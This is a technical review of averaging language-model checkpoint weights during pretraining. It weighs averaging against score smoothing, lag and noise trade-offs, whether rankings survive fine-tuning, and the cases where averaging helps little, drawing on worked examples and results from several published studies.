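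In *MaP*, Wang and colleagues argue against using a moving average of scores because, when a model is improving quickly, old scores pull the average below the current model's performance. They describe an averaged model as the centre of the region that training currently occupies, and say it scores higher than the mean score of its checkpoints and can beat the best of them. As evidence, they plot raw scores, a moving average of those scores, and the scores of models made by averaging the weights of five checkpoints.

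Score averaging does lag, but so does weight averaging, because both methods combine checkpoints of the same ages. Qiao and colleagues prefer averaging only the latest checkpoints to avoid stale parameters from much earlier ones. The averaged model's higher score can hide its lag. Suppose that raw scores rise by 0.5 points per checkpoint. The mean of five scores is then 1 point below the newest checkpoint's expected score. If averaging the weights also recovers 3 points lost to parameter noise, the averaged model scores 2 points above the newest checkpoint, even though its weights are on average two checkpoint intervals old.

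The lag would become visible if training suddenly changed, for example if a developer switched to better data. A five-checkpoint average of either kind would still include checkpoints from before the switch until five new ones had been saved. One curve can therefore be higher than another without being more up to date.

Lag also matters less when a developer compares two runs at the same step. With a five-checkpoint window, a run that gains 0.5 points per checkpoint lags by 1 point and one that gains 0.4 lags by 0.8, so score averaging distorts the gap by only 0.2 points. To estimate the current level, a developer can fit a straight line to the five scores and take its value at the newest checkpoint. This removes the lag if progress is steady, but if the noise is independent across checkpoints, the estimate has three times the variance of a plain mean.

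Averaged models also do not always beat the best checkpoint in the window. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* compares 22 averaged models with the raw checkpoint that its developers had selected. The selected checkpoint stayed ahead on the English tests, with a normalised accuracy of 77.39 against 77.28 for the best uniform average. The gap is tiny, and the comparison favours the selected checkpoint because the developers had picked it partly for its scores.

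An averaged model can score higher without giving a better estimate of the current checkpoint's ability. If the newest checkpoint has an expected score of 47 and the averaged model scores 50, then 50 overestimates that checkpoint by 3 points. Wang and colleagues reply that developers instead want evaluation to measure the model's underlying ability at that stage of training. They take this to be roughly what the model could achieve after a decay phase.

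This is the strongest reason to average weights, and it can change which run looks better. For example, suppose run A has a higher learning rate than run B, so it makes more progress but loses 3 points to parameter noise, while run B loses 1. This example assumes that the noise is independent across checkpoints, that scores are otherwise flat, and that a decay phase would remove all the noise.

| Run | Mean of ten raw scores | Average of ten checkpoints' weights | After a decay phase |
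|---|---|---|---|
| A, higher learning rate | 47 | 49.7 | 50 |
| B, lower learning rate | 48 | 48.9 | 49 |

Averaging scores would rank run B higher however many checkpoints the developer used, although run A would produce the better finished model. If noise lowered both runs' scores by the same amount, the two methods would rank the runs the same way. The choice of method therefore matters most when runs differ in learning rate, batch size or stage of training, and less when they differ only in data.

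NVIDIA's experience suggests that noise can lower scores substantially. During the stable phase of *Nemotron 3 Super*, averaged models scored 2 to 4 points higher than raw checkpoints on the mean of 12 benchmarks. A moving average of the raw checkpoints' scores would have missed that gain. The comparison slightly favours weight averaging, because NVIDIA took the best of three window lengths at each point in training. Averaging also replaced decay runs that would have taken about 16% of the pretraining compute.

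No published study appears to compare weight averaging and score averaging on decision accuracy. *MaP* shows only curves for the two methods and doesn't test which one predicts later results better, and Heineman and colleagues averaged only scores. A direct test could reuse their design. For each of the 25 datasets, a researcher would average the weights of the small model's last five checkpoints and test the averaged model. The researcher would then check whether the new ranking matches the large models' ranking more often than the ranking by mean scores does.

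## Does a steadier curve lead to better choices between models?

Averaging checkpoints probably helps developers choose between models, but no published study appears to have measured how many wrong choices it prevents. The best evidence comes from training on long texts, where averaged checkpoints gave nearly the same results as models that had gone through a decay phase. Averaging cannot remove differences between separate runs. It also doesn't help when steady scores fail to predict how a model will do after further training.

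### Differences between runs

Suppose a developer trains one model on each of two datasets. One model may score higher because of its initial weights or the order of its training text, and averaging checkpoints within each run cannot correct for that.

Huang and colleagues set this out formally in *Trajectory Soup*. They assume that the loss is bowl-shaped near its minimum, and divide the expected excess loss of an average of *K* checkpoints from one run into three parts:

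$$B(K) + \frac{V_{\text{intra}}}{K_{\text{eff}}(K)} + V_{\text{inter}}.$$

*B* is the loss caused by the mean model's distance from the minimum. *V*intra comes from noise within the run, and averaging checkpoints divides it by their effective number, *K*eff, which is below *K* when their noise is positively correlated. *V*inter comes from lasting differences between runs, so averaging checkpoints from one run does not reduce it. Also averaging across *N* independent runs divides both variance terms by *N*.

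The experiments used a mixture-of-experts model with 7.9 billion parameters and several branches trained from one checkpoint. They compared averages of 12 checkpoints from a single branch with averages of six checkpoints from each of two branches. The two-branch average took twice as much training, but it scored higher at every training length compared, so sampling one branch more densely did not make up for the missing branch. The branches shared all their training before they split, and models trained separately from the start would probably differ more.

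An invented example shows what this means for a choice between two recipes. Suppose recipe A is truly better by 0.5 points. Noise within a run has a standard deviation of 1 point and is independent across checkpoints, and repeated runs of one recipe differ by a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If all of these errors follow a normal distribution, the developer picks A this often:

| Runs per recipe | Checkpoints averaged per run | Standard deviation of the measured gap | Chance of picking A |
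|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.58 | 62% |
| 1 | 10 | 0.84 | 72% |
| 1 | Unlimited | 0.71 | 76% |
| 3 | 1 | 0.91 | 71% |
| 3 | 10 | 0.48 | 85% |

Averaging ten checkpoints helps about as much as training each model three times, and takes almost no compute. Averaging more than ten adds at most 4 percentage points, and only more training runs can improve the result much further.

Developers can check with little extra compute whether a result depends on the window. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* averaged scores over windows that began at different checkpoints. For every starting checkpoint, bracket training improved general benchmark scores in 11 of the 12 pairs of models, and the mean gain changed by at most 0.3 points. But this check can't show whether a result depends on the random seed, which changed the sign of the paper's BLiMP result for one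 pair.

### Curves that stop crossing

In *MaP*, Wang and colleagues trained models on three collections of text, one rich in mathematics, one in code and one in general knowledge, and compared the models on benchmarks for each subject. The raw curves often crossed, and on mathematics and code they still rose and fell sharply late in training, so the collection that scored best changed during training. With averaged checkpoints, the curves separated, and the model trained on each subject stayed ahead on the matching benchmark.

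This result is expected if averaging reveals real differences, since training on mathematics should help with mathematics. But this is an easy test, because developers more often have to choose between two similar mixtures, where the true gap is small and nobody knows in advance which is better.

Smoothing also makes curves cross less often when the models are equally good. Suppose two runs of the same recipe have equal expected scores and independent noise. The run with the higher score changes at 50% of steps with raw checkpoints, but at only about 20% with a moving average of five and 14% with a moving average of ten. If the two runs also differ slightly because of their seeds, their averaged curves can stay apart for the whole of training, and a developer would see one run as clearly better even though the recipes are identical.

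Wang and colleagues present this experiment as evidence that averaging reduces variance between runs. But they plot only one curve per collection, and measuring that variance requires several runs on each. Repeating the three runs with new seeds would show whether the same collection still comes out best on the averaged curves.

### Rankings before and after fine-tuning

*MaP* also tests whether scores from pretraining predict which models will do best after further training. Wang and colleagues trained 12 small models, each using 243 million parameters per token, with different strategies, such as varied learning rate schedules. They then gave all 12 the same supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example instructions and answers.

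Their measure is the share of model pairs whose order reverses after fine-tuning. It is 0% if the ranking stays the same and about 50% if the earlier ranking does not predict the later one. Of the 66 pairs among twelve models, 33 (50%) reversed with greedy decoding and 15 (22.73%) with Pass@16. The share fell steadily as *k* in Pass@*k* rose from 1 to 16.

This experiment shows that scoring the same models differently, in this case with Pass@k, can greatly improve a forecast, but it provides no evidence that averaging their weights would too.

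With only 12 models, even the Pass@k estimate is rough. If the two rankings were unrelated, the share of reversals would vary around 50% with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. The Pass@16 result is about 2.5 standard deviations below 50%, so it is unlikely to be chance. The greedy result is less conclusive, because a weak but real relationship could also produce 50% reversals. The comparison also depends on how one scores the fine-tuned models. If Pass@16 ranks the models at both stages, part of the improvement may come from less noise in the later ranking.

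Averaging weights would be worth trying on these same models. Parameter noise can make raw checkpoints trained with different learning rate schedules rank in the wrong order, and Pass@k does not remove that noise.

### When averaging changes the winner

Earlier work on image recognition shows that averaging can change which model looks best, as well as how clearly it leads. *Post-Hoc Reversal* (Ranjan, Garg and colleagues, 2024) studies three operations that developers apply after training: averaging weights, ensembling, and temperature scaling, which adjusts a model's confidence by dividing all its logits by one number. In a post-hoc reversal, one model beats another before such an operation but loses to it afterwards.

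One experiment used image classifiers trained on versions of CIFAR-10 with different amounts of human labelling error. At each epoch (one pass through the training data), the averaged model used the mean of the weights from all epochs so far. On the version with about 40% wrong labels, the raw model's error rose between epochs 5 and 50 while the averaged model's error fell, so a developer watching only the raw model would have stopped training far too early.

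The table gives test error in percent. The third column uses the epoch at which the raw model did best on separate validation data, and the last uses the epoch at which the averaged model did best. The averaged models also had temperature scaling, which does not affect these figures because it does not change which answer a model ranks first.

| Dataset | Raw model | Averaged, epoch chosen on raw models | Averaged, epoch chosen on averaged models |
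|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original labels | 9.75 | 9.09 | 9.10 |
| CIFAR-10, about 17% wrong labels | 28.63 | 27.13 | 24.84 |
| CIFAR-10, about 40% wrong labels | 46.84 | 46.12 | 44.14 |
| FMoW satellite images | 43.20 | 42.69 | 39.92 |

On the original labels, it made no difference which models the developer used to choose the epoch. On the other three datasets, using averaged models to choose it gained 2.0 to 2.8 points more.

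Ranjan and colleagues attribute the reversal to how models learn wrong labels. A model keeps learning useful patterns from correctly labelled images while it memorises the mislabelled ones. Its predictions on mislabelled training images changed between epochs about twice as often as those on correctly labelled images, so averaging cancels more of what the model learned from the wrong labels. As this explanation predicts, averaging lowered training error on the correct labels and raised it on the wrong ones.

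Learning rate schedules showed the same pattern. On the satellite images, a constant learning rate gave the worst raw models but the best models after averaging or ensembling. A developer who compared schedules on raw models and averaged only the winner would have rejected the best schedule.

Ranjan and colleagues recommend making such choices on averaged models whenever the final model will also be an average. They also tested this on a language model, fine-tuning LLaMA-2-7B for six epochs on a small set of conversations. The raw model got 32.84% of next tokens wrong. Averaging reduced this to 30.81% when they chose the epoch using raw models, and to 29.68% when they chose it using averaged models. MMLU accuracy changed much less, from 46.64% for the raw model to 47.03% for the average with the lower error.

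Memorised errors probably matter less in pretraining, which repeats little of its text. The result for learning rates is more relevant, since raw checkpoints from a language model trained at a constant rate also perform worse than the model would after averaging or decay.

### Averages as a substitute for decayed models

Qiao and colleagues tested whether averaged checkpoints could stand in for decayed models in deciding how much training on long texts is worth doing. Their main measure, LongPPL, is the exponential of the loss on tokens that a reference model predicts well given the whole text but badly given only the nearby part. These tokens made up 1.4% of their test set.

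They took a model with 513 million parameters and tried 25 combinations of earlier training (22 to 110 billion tokens) and long-text training (2.5 to 12.3 billion tokens). For each combination, they compared three models: one whose learning rate had decayed linearly, the raw checkpoint from a constant-rate run, and the average of that run's last four checkpoints. They measured agreement with Lin's concordance coefficient,

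$$\frac{2r\,\sigma_d\,\sigma_c}{(\mu_d-\mu_c)^2+\sigma_d^2+\sigma_c^2},$$

where *r* is the correlation between the two sets of results, and σ and μ are the standard deviation and mean of each set (*d* for the decayed models, *c* for the raw or averaged models from constant-rate runs). The difference between the means lowers the coefficient if one set is consistently higher, even if the two are perfectly correlated. Raw checkpoints had higher and noisier values than the decayed models, while the averages closely matched them.

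This agreement saves a lot of training. A decayed run gives a result for only one training length, so covering five lengths takes five runs and 36.8 billion tokens of long text. A single constant-rate run covers all five lengths with 12.3 billion tokens.

However, the 25 combinations are easy to rank because they differ in how much training the model received. The averages' close match to the decayed models is good evidence that averages measure the right thing, but the experiment did not test whether comparing averages would show which of two datasets or recipes is better after the same length of training.

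Qiao and colleagues then tested whether averages could predict later results. They fitted

$$\log(\text{LongPPL}) = d + aP^{-\alpha} + bS^{-\beta} + cL^{-\gamma},$$

where *P* is the number of parameters (leaving out the embeddings), *S* the tokens of earlier training and *L* the tokens of long-text training. The other symbols are constants that they estimated from four smaller model sizes. The formula predicted 24 averaged checkpoints of a 1.22-billion-parameter model with a mean error of 0.66%, although that run reached about 100 billion long-text tokens, more than eight times the largest amount used for fitting.

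Repeated runs, as well as averaging, steadied the fit. For the four smaller sizes, Qiao and colleagues trained each constant-rate run three times and used the mean result, which reduces the effect of differences between runs. They fitted the formula to decayed models and to averages but not to raw checkpoints, so the accurate prediction doesn't show how much worse a forecast from raw checkpoints would have been.

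The choice of spacing hardly mattered. Across 11 points in the 1.22B run, mean LongPPL was 2.284 for raw checkpoints. Averaging four checkpoints lowered it to 2.210 when they were 0.8 billion tokens apart and to 2.198 when they were 4.1 billion apart. More elaborate ways of combining checkpoints did not help. On the 513M model, the raw final checkpoint had a LongPPL of 3.623 and an exponential average 3.472. TIES, a method designed to merge models fine-tuned for different tasks, gave 3.795. It discards small changes in the weights, and Qiao and colleagues suggest that these consistent changes contain part of what the run has learned.

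### Does the advantage survive later training?

Developers usually train a pretrained model further before releasing it, so Qiao and colleagues took raw and averaged checkpoints from seven points in the 1.22B run and gave both the same further training. RULER tests whether a model can find and combine information in long texts.

| Test | Stage | Points compared | Raw | Average of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
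| LongPPL (lower is better) | During the run | 24 | 2.312 | 2.241 |
| RULER, 32,000 tokens | During the run | 24 | 44.29 | 45.48 |
| RULER, 128,000 tokens | After training on longer texts | 7 | 39.88 | 40.48 |
| Four long-text benchmarks | After fine-tuning on 2.1B tokens | 7 | 23.91 | 24.42 |
| Four long-text benchmarks | After fine-tuning on 4.2B tokens | 7 | 27.98 | 27.82 |
| Search and tool-use tasks | After fine-tuning on 4.2B tokens | 7 | 35.21 | 35.37 |

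The averaged checkpoints scored 1.2 points higher than the raw ones on RULER during the run, but this lead shrank with further training and had disappeared on the long-text benchmarks after the longer fine-tuning. The raw checkpoints then led by 0.16 points, which is too small to mean much with only one random seed. Qiao and colleagues suggest, tentatively, that the advantage of averaging may survive a little more training of a similar kind but fade after longer training or a larger change of data and objective. They cite Yano and colleagues, who similarly found that lowering the learning rate can improve pretraining scores yet produce a worse model after fine-tuning. Qiao and colleagues conclude that averaging is mainly a way to observe a run.

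The averaged curve can be a useful forecast even if the averaged weights are not a better starting point for fine-tuning. It suggested that more long-text training was worthwhile, and the fine-tuned models also improved with more of it. Between 8 and 99 billion tokens of long-text training, the benchmark mean after the longer fine-tuning rose from 26.49 to 29.97 for models that started from averages, and from 26.40 to 29.49 for those that started from raw checkpoints. The raw RULER curve also rose overall, so a developer who waited for enough checkpoints could have made the same decision without averaging. Averaging would matter more to someone deciding from a few neighbouring checkpoints.

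*Trajectory Soup* also tests whether a ranking lasts. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned five models made by averaging checkpoints in different ways. The models' overall scores ranged from 68.43 to 68.96 before fine-tuning and from 61.05 to 61.52 afterwards, and all five stayed in the same order. If the order after fine-tuning were random, it would match the earlier order one time in 120.

The agreement is weaker within individual subjects. On code, six of the ten pairs of models switched order after fine-tuning, and the three models that had scored highest before it scored lowest afterwards. The overall order may have matched partly by luck, since only half a point separated the best model from the worst. All five models were averages, so the comparison does not show whether raw checkpoints would have predicted the final order less well.

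### Steady scores that still mislead

A developer could measure a model's current ability perfectly and still choose badly if current ability poorly predicts the final result. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) trained six branches from one partly pretrained checkpoint. The branches differed only in the last 500 million tokens of pretraining, equal to between 0.1% and 1% of the tokens before them. After the same supervised fine-tuning, the six scored within about a point of one another on following instructions, refusing requests and general capability.

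The next stage of training was also identical for all six branches, but it led to very different results, both with preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, and with reinforcement learning. Less noisy scores would only have made the branches look more interchangeable.

Sometimes the ranking turns upside down. Aphale and Liu, in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, studied models that first go through supervised fine-tuning and then through GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. GRPO samples a group of answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's mean. If all the answers are right or all are wrong, none stands out and the model learns nothing from that problem. For a group of *g* answers, each correct with probability *p*, the variance that drives learning is

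$$p(1-p)\,\frac{g-1}{g}.$$

With eight independent answers, all eight get the same reward less than 1% of the time if *p* is 0.5, but 85% of the time if *p* is 0.02. Long fine-tuning can make identical rewards more common by reducing the variety of a model's answers. Aphale and Liu fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B for between 1.0 and 5.8 epochs and then applied GRPO. With more fine-tuning, the best Pass@10 reached during GRPO fell from 0.806 to 0.481. Checkpoints that scored higher on single attempts before GRPO tended to do worse after it. These figures are means over three seeds, so the reversal is unlikely to be noise that averaging could have removed.

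Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, found a related problem with training data for mathematical reasoning. Models fine-tuned only on short examples sometimes scored higher at first, but after reinforcement learning they often did worse than models fine-tuned on examples of varied length.

A different measure may help more than a steadier one in such cases. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) describes work in which the loss on held-out data and Pass@k with a large *k* predicted results after reinforcement learning better than fine-tuning scores did. The Pass@k result fits *MaP*'s ranking experiment, where raising *k* also improved the forecast. The choice of benchmark matters as well. *The Magic Correlations* (Fan, Paparas and colleagues, 2026) examines whether rankings from pretraining persist after supervised fine-tuning, and reports that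 their reliability "varies dramatically".

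## When does averaging do little or make results worse?

Averaging checkpoints does little when the learning rate is already near zero, because the weights then contain little noise to remove. It makes results worse when the window includes much weaker earlier checkpoints and the resulting lag hurts more than the noise reduction helps. It also doesn't remove measurement noise, which can hide most of the benefit on a small test.

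### Low learning rates

Averaging checkpoints improved scores in NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* run, but the benefit had largely disappeared by the end of training. The model has 120 billion parameters, uses 12 billion of them for each token, and trained on 25 trillion tokens. Its learning rate stayed constant until 20 trillion tokens, then fell to a hundredth of its peak over the last 5 trillion. Averaged models scored 2 to 4 points higher than raw checkpoints while the rate was constant, but the raw checkpoints caught up as it fell, and by the end their scores were largely the same.

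Sandler and colleagues' theory predicts something similar, because in it the excess loss caused by noise is proportional to the learning rate. Cutting the rate a hundredfold should therefore remove about 99% of that excess. If benchmark scores change in proportion to the loss, a 3-point gain from averaging would shrink to 0.03 points, too small to see in a plot.

Taking the best of three window lengths at each point biases NVIDIA's averaged scores slightly upward. If the three were equally good and their scores had independent noise, the best would score, on average, about 0.85 standard deviations above their true level. The windows share checkpoints, so the actual bias is smaller, and it is unlikely to account for a gain of 2 to 4 points. It matters more at the end of the run, where the curves coincide, because a window chosen in advance may well have scored slightly below the raw checkpoints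 there.

The training data also changed at 20 trillion tokens, to a mixture with more high-quality text. The averages at first still contained checkpoints from before the change, so lag may explain part of the early narrowing. But the widest window covers only 500 billion tokens, so every window lay entirely within the new mixture for most of the decay phase. The low learning rate better explains why the curves meet at the end.

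NVIDIA also compared averages with real decay runs on a 30-billion-parameter model. Averages that imitated a decay of about 500 billion tokens did better than real decay, as Tian and colleagues had found, but those that imitated decays of 1 or 1.5 trillion tokens did not. This is likely because weight changes made at the full learning rate differ more from those made during a real decay as the window gets longer. NVIDIA tried only the 1 − √ coefficients and one checkpoint spacing, so other settings might work better over long windows. It still chose an average over 500 billion tokens as its final base model.

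The developers of Soofi S, a German and English model with 30 billion parameters, kept a raw checkpoint instead of an average. The model's learning rate fell from 0.001 to 0.00001 over 5 trillion tokens, stayed there for 1.6 trillion and then fell to zero over the final 0.3 trillion. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* reports 22 averages of checkpoints from these late stages. Some were uniform, some were exponential, and others combined two checkpoints, with 80% or 90% of the weight on the newer one. The developers compared the averages with the last checkpoint from the period of constant learning rate, which they had already selected. The table shows that checkpoint and two of the averages.

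| Model | English bits-per-byte | German bits-per-byte | English accuracy | German accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected raw checkpoint | 0.4390 | 0.3656 | 77.39 | 80.10 |
| Uniform average of 13, final decay | 0.4396 | 0.3637 | 77.28 | 80.34 |
| Exponential average of 16, constant stretch | 0.4397 | 0.3641 | 77.37 | 80.27 |

Both averages did slightly better than the selected checkpoint in German and slightly worse in English. The uniform average includes checkpoints trained on up to 0.3 trillion more tokens, so its results combine the effects of averaging and extra training. The exponential average is a cleaner comparison, because the selected checkpoint is the newest one in its window. It gained 0.17 points of accuracy in German and lost 0.02 in English. But it gives much more weight to the newest checkpoints, so it was bound to resemble the selected one.

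The developers kept the raw checkpoint because the averages did not clearly beat it in both languages. When they ranked the candidates on each of the four measures, however, the uniform average had the best mean rank, 3.00, while the selected checkpoint had 9.25. Ranks don't reflect how small the differences are, so the models are most fairly described as nearly tied.

Ajroldi, Orvieto and Geiping (2025) ran a more controlled test in *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?*, using seven tasks from AlgoPerf, a benchmark for training algorithms. None of the tasks is language model pretraining, and the closest is machine translation. On the speech recognition task, they trained the same model with three learning rate schedules: the rate stayed at its peak, fell to half its peak, or fell to zero. Averaging improved the model during training under all three. At the end of training, it still helped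 substantially when the rate had stayed at its peak or halved, but it made almost no difference when the rate had reached zero.

The main benefit of averaging is getting a good model earlier. Across the AlgoPerf tasks, averaged models needed on average 78% as many steps as raw models to reach a target score, but their best scores over a full run were only slightly higher.

Ajroldi and colleagues also tried averaging without learning rate decay. This gave worse final results than decay on every task except medical image reconstruction, where the results varied widely between runs. By contrast, Tian and colleagues and ByteDance found that averaging matched or beat decay in language models. The different schedules could explain this. The AlgoPerf runs lowered the learning rate over nearly the whole of training, while the decayed language models did so only in a short final phase, and NVIDIA's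 tests suggest that averaging can match a short decay more easily than a long one.

All of these comparisons concern how high the scores are. Averaging may still steady a score curve when it no longer raises the scores much, since it steadied the LLM-jp models' scores at a fairly low learning rate.

### When is partial averaging better?

Averaging can remove noise and still give a worse model, as with the checkpoints that drift steadily towards a minimum. Ousherovitch and Wang reduce this problem by mixing the average with the newest checkpoint, a method they call terminal shrinkage averaging:

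$$\hat\theta_T(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_T + \alpha\,\bar\theta.$$

Here θ*ₜ* is the newest checkpoint, θ̄ is the uniform average of the last *n* checkpoints, including the newest, and α is the weight on the average. An α of 0 gives the raw checkpoint, and an α of 1 gives the full average. With eight checkpoints and α = 0.4, the newest one counts for 65% and the other seven for 5% each.

They assume that the loss is bowl-shaped near the end of training. The expected excess loss is then

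$$R(\alpha) = R(0) + \alpha\,(G_{\text{lag}} - G_{\text{noise}}) + \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\left(\|A\|_H^2 + V_q\right).$$

*G*lag is the rate at which the loss starts to rise as the mix moves towards older weights. *G*noise is the rate at which it starts to fall because noise cancels. *A* is the distance that training has moved, on average over many imagined runs, between the centre of the window and the newest checkpoint. The subscript *H* means that steep directions count for more. *V*q is the variance of the difference between the noise in the average and the noise in the newest checkpoint, weighted in the same way.

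Some averaging helps if *G*noise is larger than *G*lag. The best share is

$$\alpha^* = \frac{G_{\text{noise}} - G_{\text{lag}}}{\|A\|_H^2 + V_q},$$

provided that this lies between 0 and 1. If it is negative, the raw checkpoint is best, and if it is above 1, the full average is best. Because the curve is a parabola, the full average beats the raw checkpoint only when α* is above 0.5. So full averaging can do harm in a run where partial averaging helps.

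The main experiments used a model with 286 million parameters, trained for 3,000 steps. The learning rate fell to a floor, a set percentage of its peak, and stayed there. Ousherovitch and Wang averaged eight checkpoints taken 32 steps apart and repeated each run with five different data orders. With a 5% floor, a share of 0.40 lowered validation loss by 0.000794 bits per byte, while full averaging raised it by 0.000734. Both changes are below 0.1% of the loss.

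They then raised the floor to 10% and 15%, which leaves more noise in the raw checkpoints. In the table, positive numbers mean that averaging lowered the loss. The full-averaging figures for the two higher floors come from the parabola the researchers fitted to their results.

| Learning rate floor | Best α tested | Gain at that α | Gain from full averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.40 | 0.0008 | −0.0007 |
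| 10% | 0.55 | 0.0021 | about 0.0007 |
| 15% | 0.70 | 0.0055 | about 0.0045 |

The parabola fits very closely. In five separate runs with a 10% floor, full averaging gave a measured gain of 0.0007, matching the calculated figure. As the theory predicts, more averaging works better in a noisier run, and full averaging starts to help rather than hurt once the best share exceeds one half. The researchers found the same pattern with a different optimiser, AdamW.

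Averaging helps more when the floor is higher, but most of the extra gain makes up for a worse raw checkpoint. Raising the floor from 5% to 15% worsened the raw checkpoint by 0.0038 bits per byte. With α fixed at 0.55, the benefit of averaging grew by 0.0046, so the final model improved by 0.0008. With a 10% floor, the final model's improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

These runs were also unusually short. Each used about 98 million tokens, fewer than the model has parameters, so the model was probably still improving quickly when training ended. Lag is likely to matter less in a long pretraining run.

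The best amount of averaging also differs between parts of a model. With a 10% floor, the best combination tested gave the average a share of 0.65 in the large matrices inside the model, 0.45 in the output matrix, and zero in the input embeddings, which turn each token into numbers. Separate shares improved the loss by only 0.00015 more than a single share did, so a developer gives up little by using one share for the whole model.

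### Did downstream scores improve?

Ousherovitch and Wang tested a larger model on CORE, a combined score over 22 tasks. They trained it with three random seeds, using a 15% floor and α = 0.70, and compared it with a model trained for the same number of steps without the floor or averaging. Validation loss fell for every seed, by an average of 0.00065 bits per byte. The mean CORE score rose from 0.249 to 0.258, with gains of 0.003, 0.012 and 0.011 for the three seeds.

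With only three seeds, a 95% confidence interval for the mean gain runs from about −0.003 to 0.021, which includes zero. Only one seed passed 0.2565, the benchmark's threshold for the ability of GPT-2, an early language model. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the full recipe improves task scores. Because the researchers changed the floor and the averaging together, it doesn't show how much either contributed, or whether averaging alone improves scores.

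### Wide windows

The same study shows how quickly lag grows with window length. The next table gives the change in validation loss from full averaging, with a 10% floor and 3,000 training steps.

| Checkpoints | Spacing (steps) | Share of the run covered | Gain from full averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 7.5% | 0.0007 |
| 32 | 16 | 16.5% | −0.0008 |
| 16 | 64 | 32% | −0.0052 |

Partial averaging was far less sensitive. With α = 0.55, it improved the loss in all nine windows that Ousherovitch and Wang tested, including one with 16 checkpoints spaced 64 steps apart.

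All three windows in the table are wide compared with those in other work. Ajroldi and colleagues found that a window of about 1% of the run, or 30 steps in a 3,000-step run, was consistently best for reaching a target score quickly, although a broad range of lengths worked on each task. NVIDIA's windows of 125 to 500 billion tokens cover 0.5% to 2% of its run. The poor results of full averaging in the small runs may therefore be due more to the width of the windows than to uniform averaging itself.

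Giving recent checkpoints more weight also reduces lag, which Wang, Shen and colleagues measure by the weighted mean age of the checkpoints. For ten checkpoints, a uniform average has a mean age of 4.5 spacings and leaves 10% of the noise variance. An average whose coefficients fall linearly with age cuts the mean age by a third, to 3 spacings, and leaves slightly more of the variance, 12.7%. They prove that if the noise is uncorrelated, linearly falling coefficients leave the least noise for any given mean age.

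The results of Ousherovitch and Wang do not fully fit this rule. They compared partial averaging (α = 0.55) with the best exponential average of the same eight checkpoints. The mean ages are similar, at 1.9 and 2.1 spacings. By the formula for uncorrelated noise, partial averaging leaves 30% of the variance and the exponential average leaves 17%. Yet the loss was 0.00016 bits per byte lower with partial averaging. Checkpoints only 32 steps apart probably share much of their noise, in which case the formula overstates how much noise the exponential average removes.

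The best balance between noise and lag also depends on what happens to the model afterwards. Developers often quantize a finished model, storing its weights with fewer bits to reduce the memory it needs. Wang, Shen and colleagues averaged ten checkpoints of a 125-million-parameter model and quantized the results. The linearly rising average did better than the uniform one with 4-bit weights but worse with 2-bit weights. They argue that coarse rounding makes a model more sensitive to noise, so it is worth accepting more lag to remove noise. Long fine-tuning can also erase the advantage of averaging, as it did in Qiao and colleagues' experiments.

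### Early training and new data

Early in training, an averaging window can cover much of the run so far, even if the same window would be narrow later on. Suppose a model gains 10 points with every tenfold increase in training tokens. The table shows how far the mean score of ten checkpoints would fall below the newest checkpoint's expected score.

| Checkpoint spacing (tokens) | Lag after 204B tokens | Lag after 1,000B tokens |
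|---|---|---|
| 4B | 0.4 points | 0.1 points |
| 8B | 0.9 points | 0.2 points |
| 16B | 2.2 points | 0.3 points |

An average helps only if removing noise gains more than this. The calculation fits the results in *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models*, where wide spacing hurt results at 204 billion tokens but mattered less later. Because the calculation treats scores as changing linearly with the weights, it probably understates the harm from including very early checkpoints, whose weights are quite different.

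Averaging early in training is not harmful in itself. Ajroldi and colleagues found that its advantage was largest early in a run, when the learning rate was still high, and shrank towards the end. A developer can get this early benefit by starting with a short window and lengthening it as progress slows.

A switch to better training data can also make an average lag. When the developers of Soofi S switched to higher-quality text, the model's training loss dropped sharply, which they attribute to the new data. Some of that drop may have occurred only because the new text was easier to predict, so its size does not measure how much the model's abilities changed.

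How long an average takes to reflect such a change depends on its coefficients. Suppose a developer averages 20 checkpoints saved 25 billion tokens apart. With uniform coefficients, checkpoints from after the change make up half of the average after 250 billion tokens. Tian and colleagues' 1 − √ coefficients give the most weight to the oldest checkpoints, so the newer ones make up only 29% at that point and reach half after 375 billion tokens. A developer can avoid the delay by starting a new window at the change, but the curve will be noisier until enough new checkpoints exist.

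Neither *Nemotron 3 Super* nor Soofi S isolates this effect, because both switched to better data just as the learning rate began to fall. The better data and the lower learning rate should each help the raw checkpoints catch up with the averages.

### Noise from the test

Averaging weights cannot remove the randomness in a model's sampled answers. If a model with averaged weights has a 50% chance of solving each of HumanEval's 164 problems and answers each problem once, sampling alone still gives its score a standard deviation of 3.9 points.

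Suppose parameter noise also contributes a standard deviation of 2 points, and averaging ten checkpoints removes 90% of the variance from that noise. The total standard deviation of the score is then as follows.

| Model tested | One answer per problem | 32 answers per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Raw checkpoint | 4.4 points | 2.1 points |
| Average of ten checkpoints | 4.0 points | 0.9 points |

With one answer per problem, averaging checkpoints reduces the total noise by only about 10%, even though it removes nearly all the parameter noise. With 32 answers per problem, it reduces the total noise by more than half. NVIDIA sampled 32 answers per problem when it tested its finished base model on code.

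Sampling noise is largest when the model has a 50% chance of solving every problem. If it had that chance on only a third of the problems, always solved some of the others and never solved the rest, the noise would be 2.3 points instead of 3.9. Greedy decoding would remove sampling noise.

Small tests are especially unreliable for comparing two averaged models. In the worst case above, with one answer per problem, the gap between their scores has a standard deviation of 5.6 points. A 3-point lead is therefore weak evidence that one model is better, however many checkpoints went into each average.

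### Conditions and expected effects

| Condition | Expected effect of averaging | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| High, constant learning rate and a fairly short window | Higher scores | Gain of 2 to 4 points in *Nemotron 3 Super* |
| Learning rate near zero | Little change in scores | *Nemotron 3 Super*, *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* and one controlled speech experiment by Ajroldi and colleagues |
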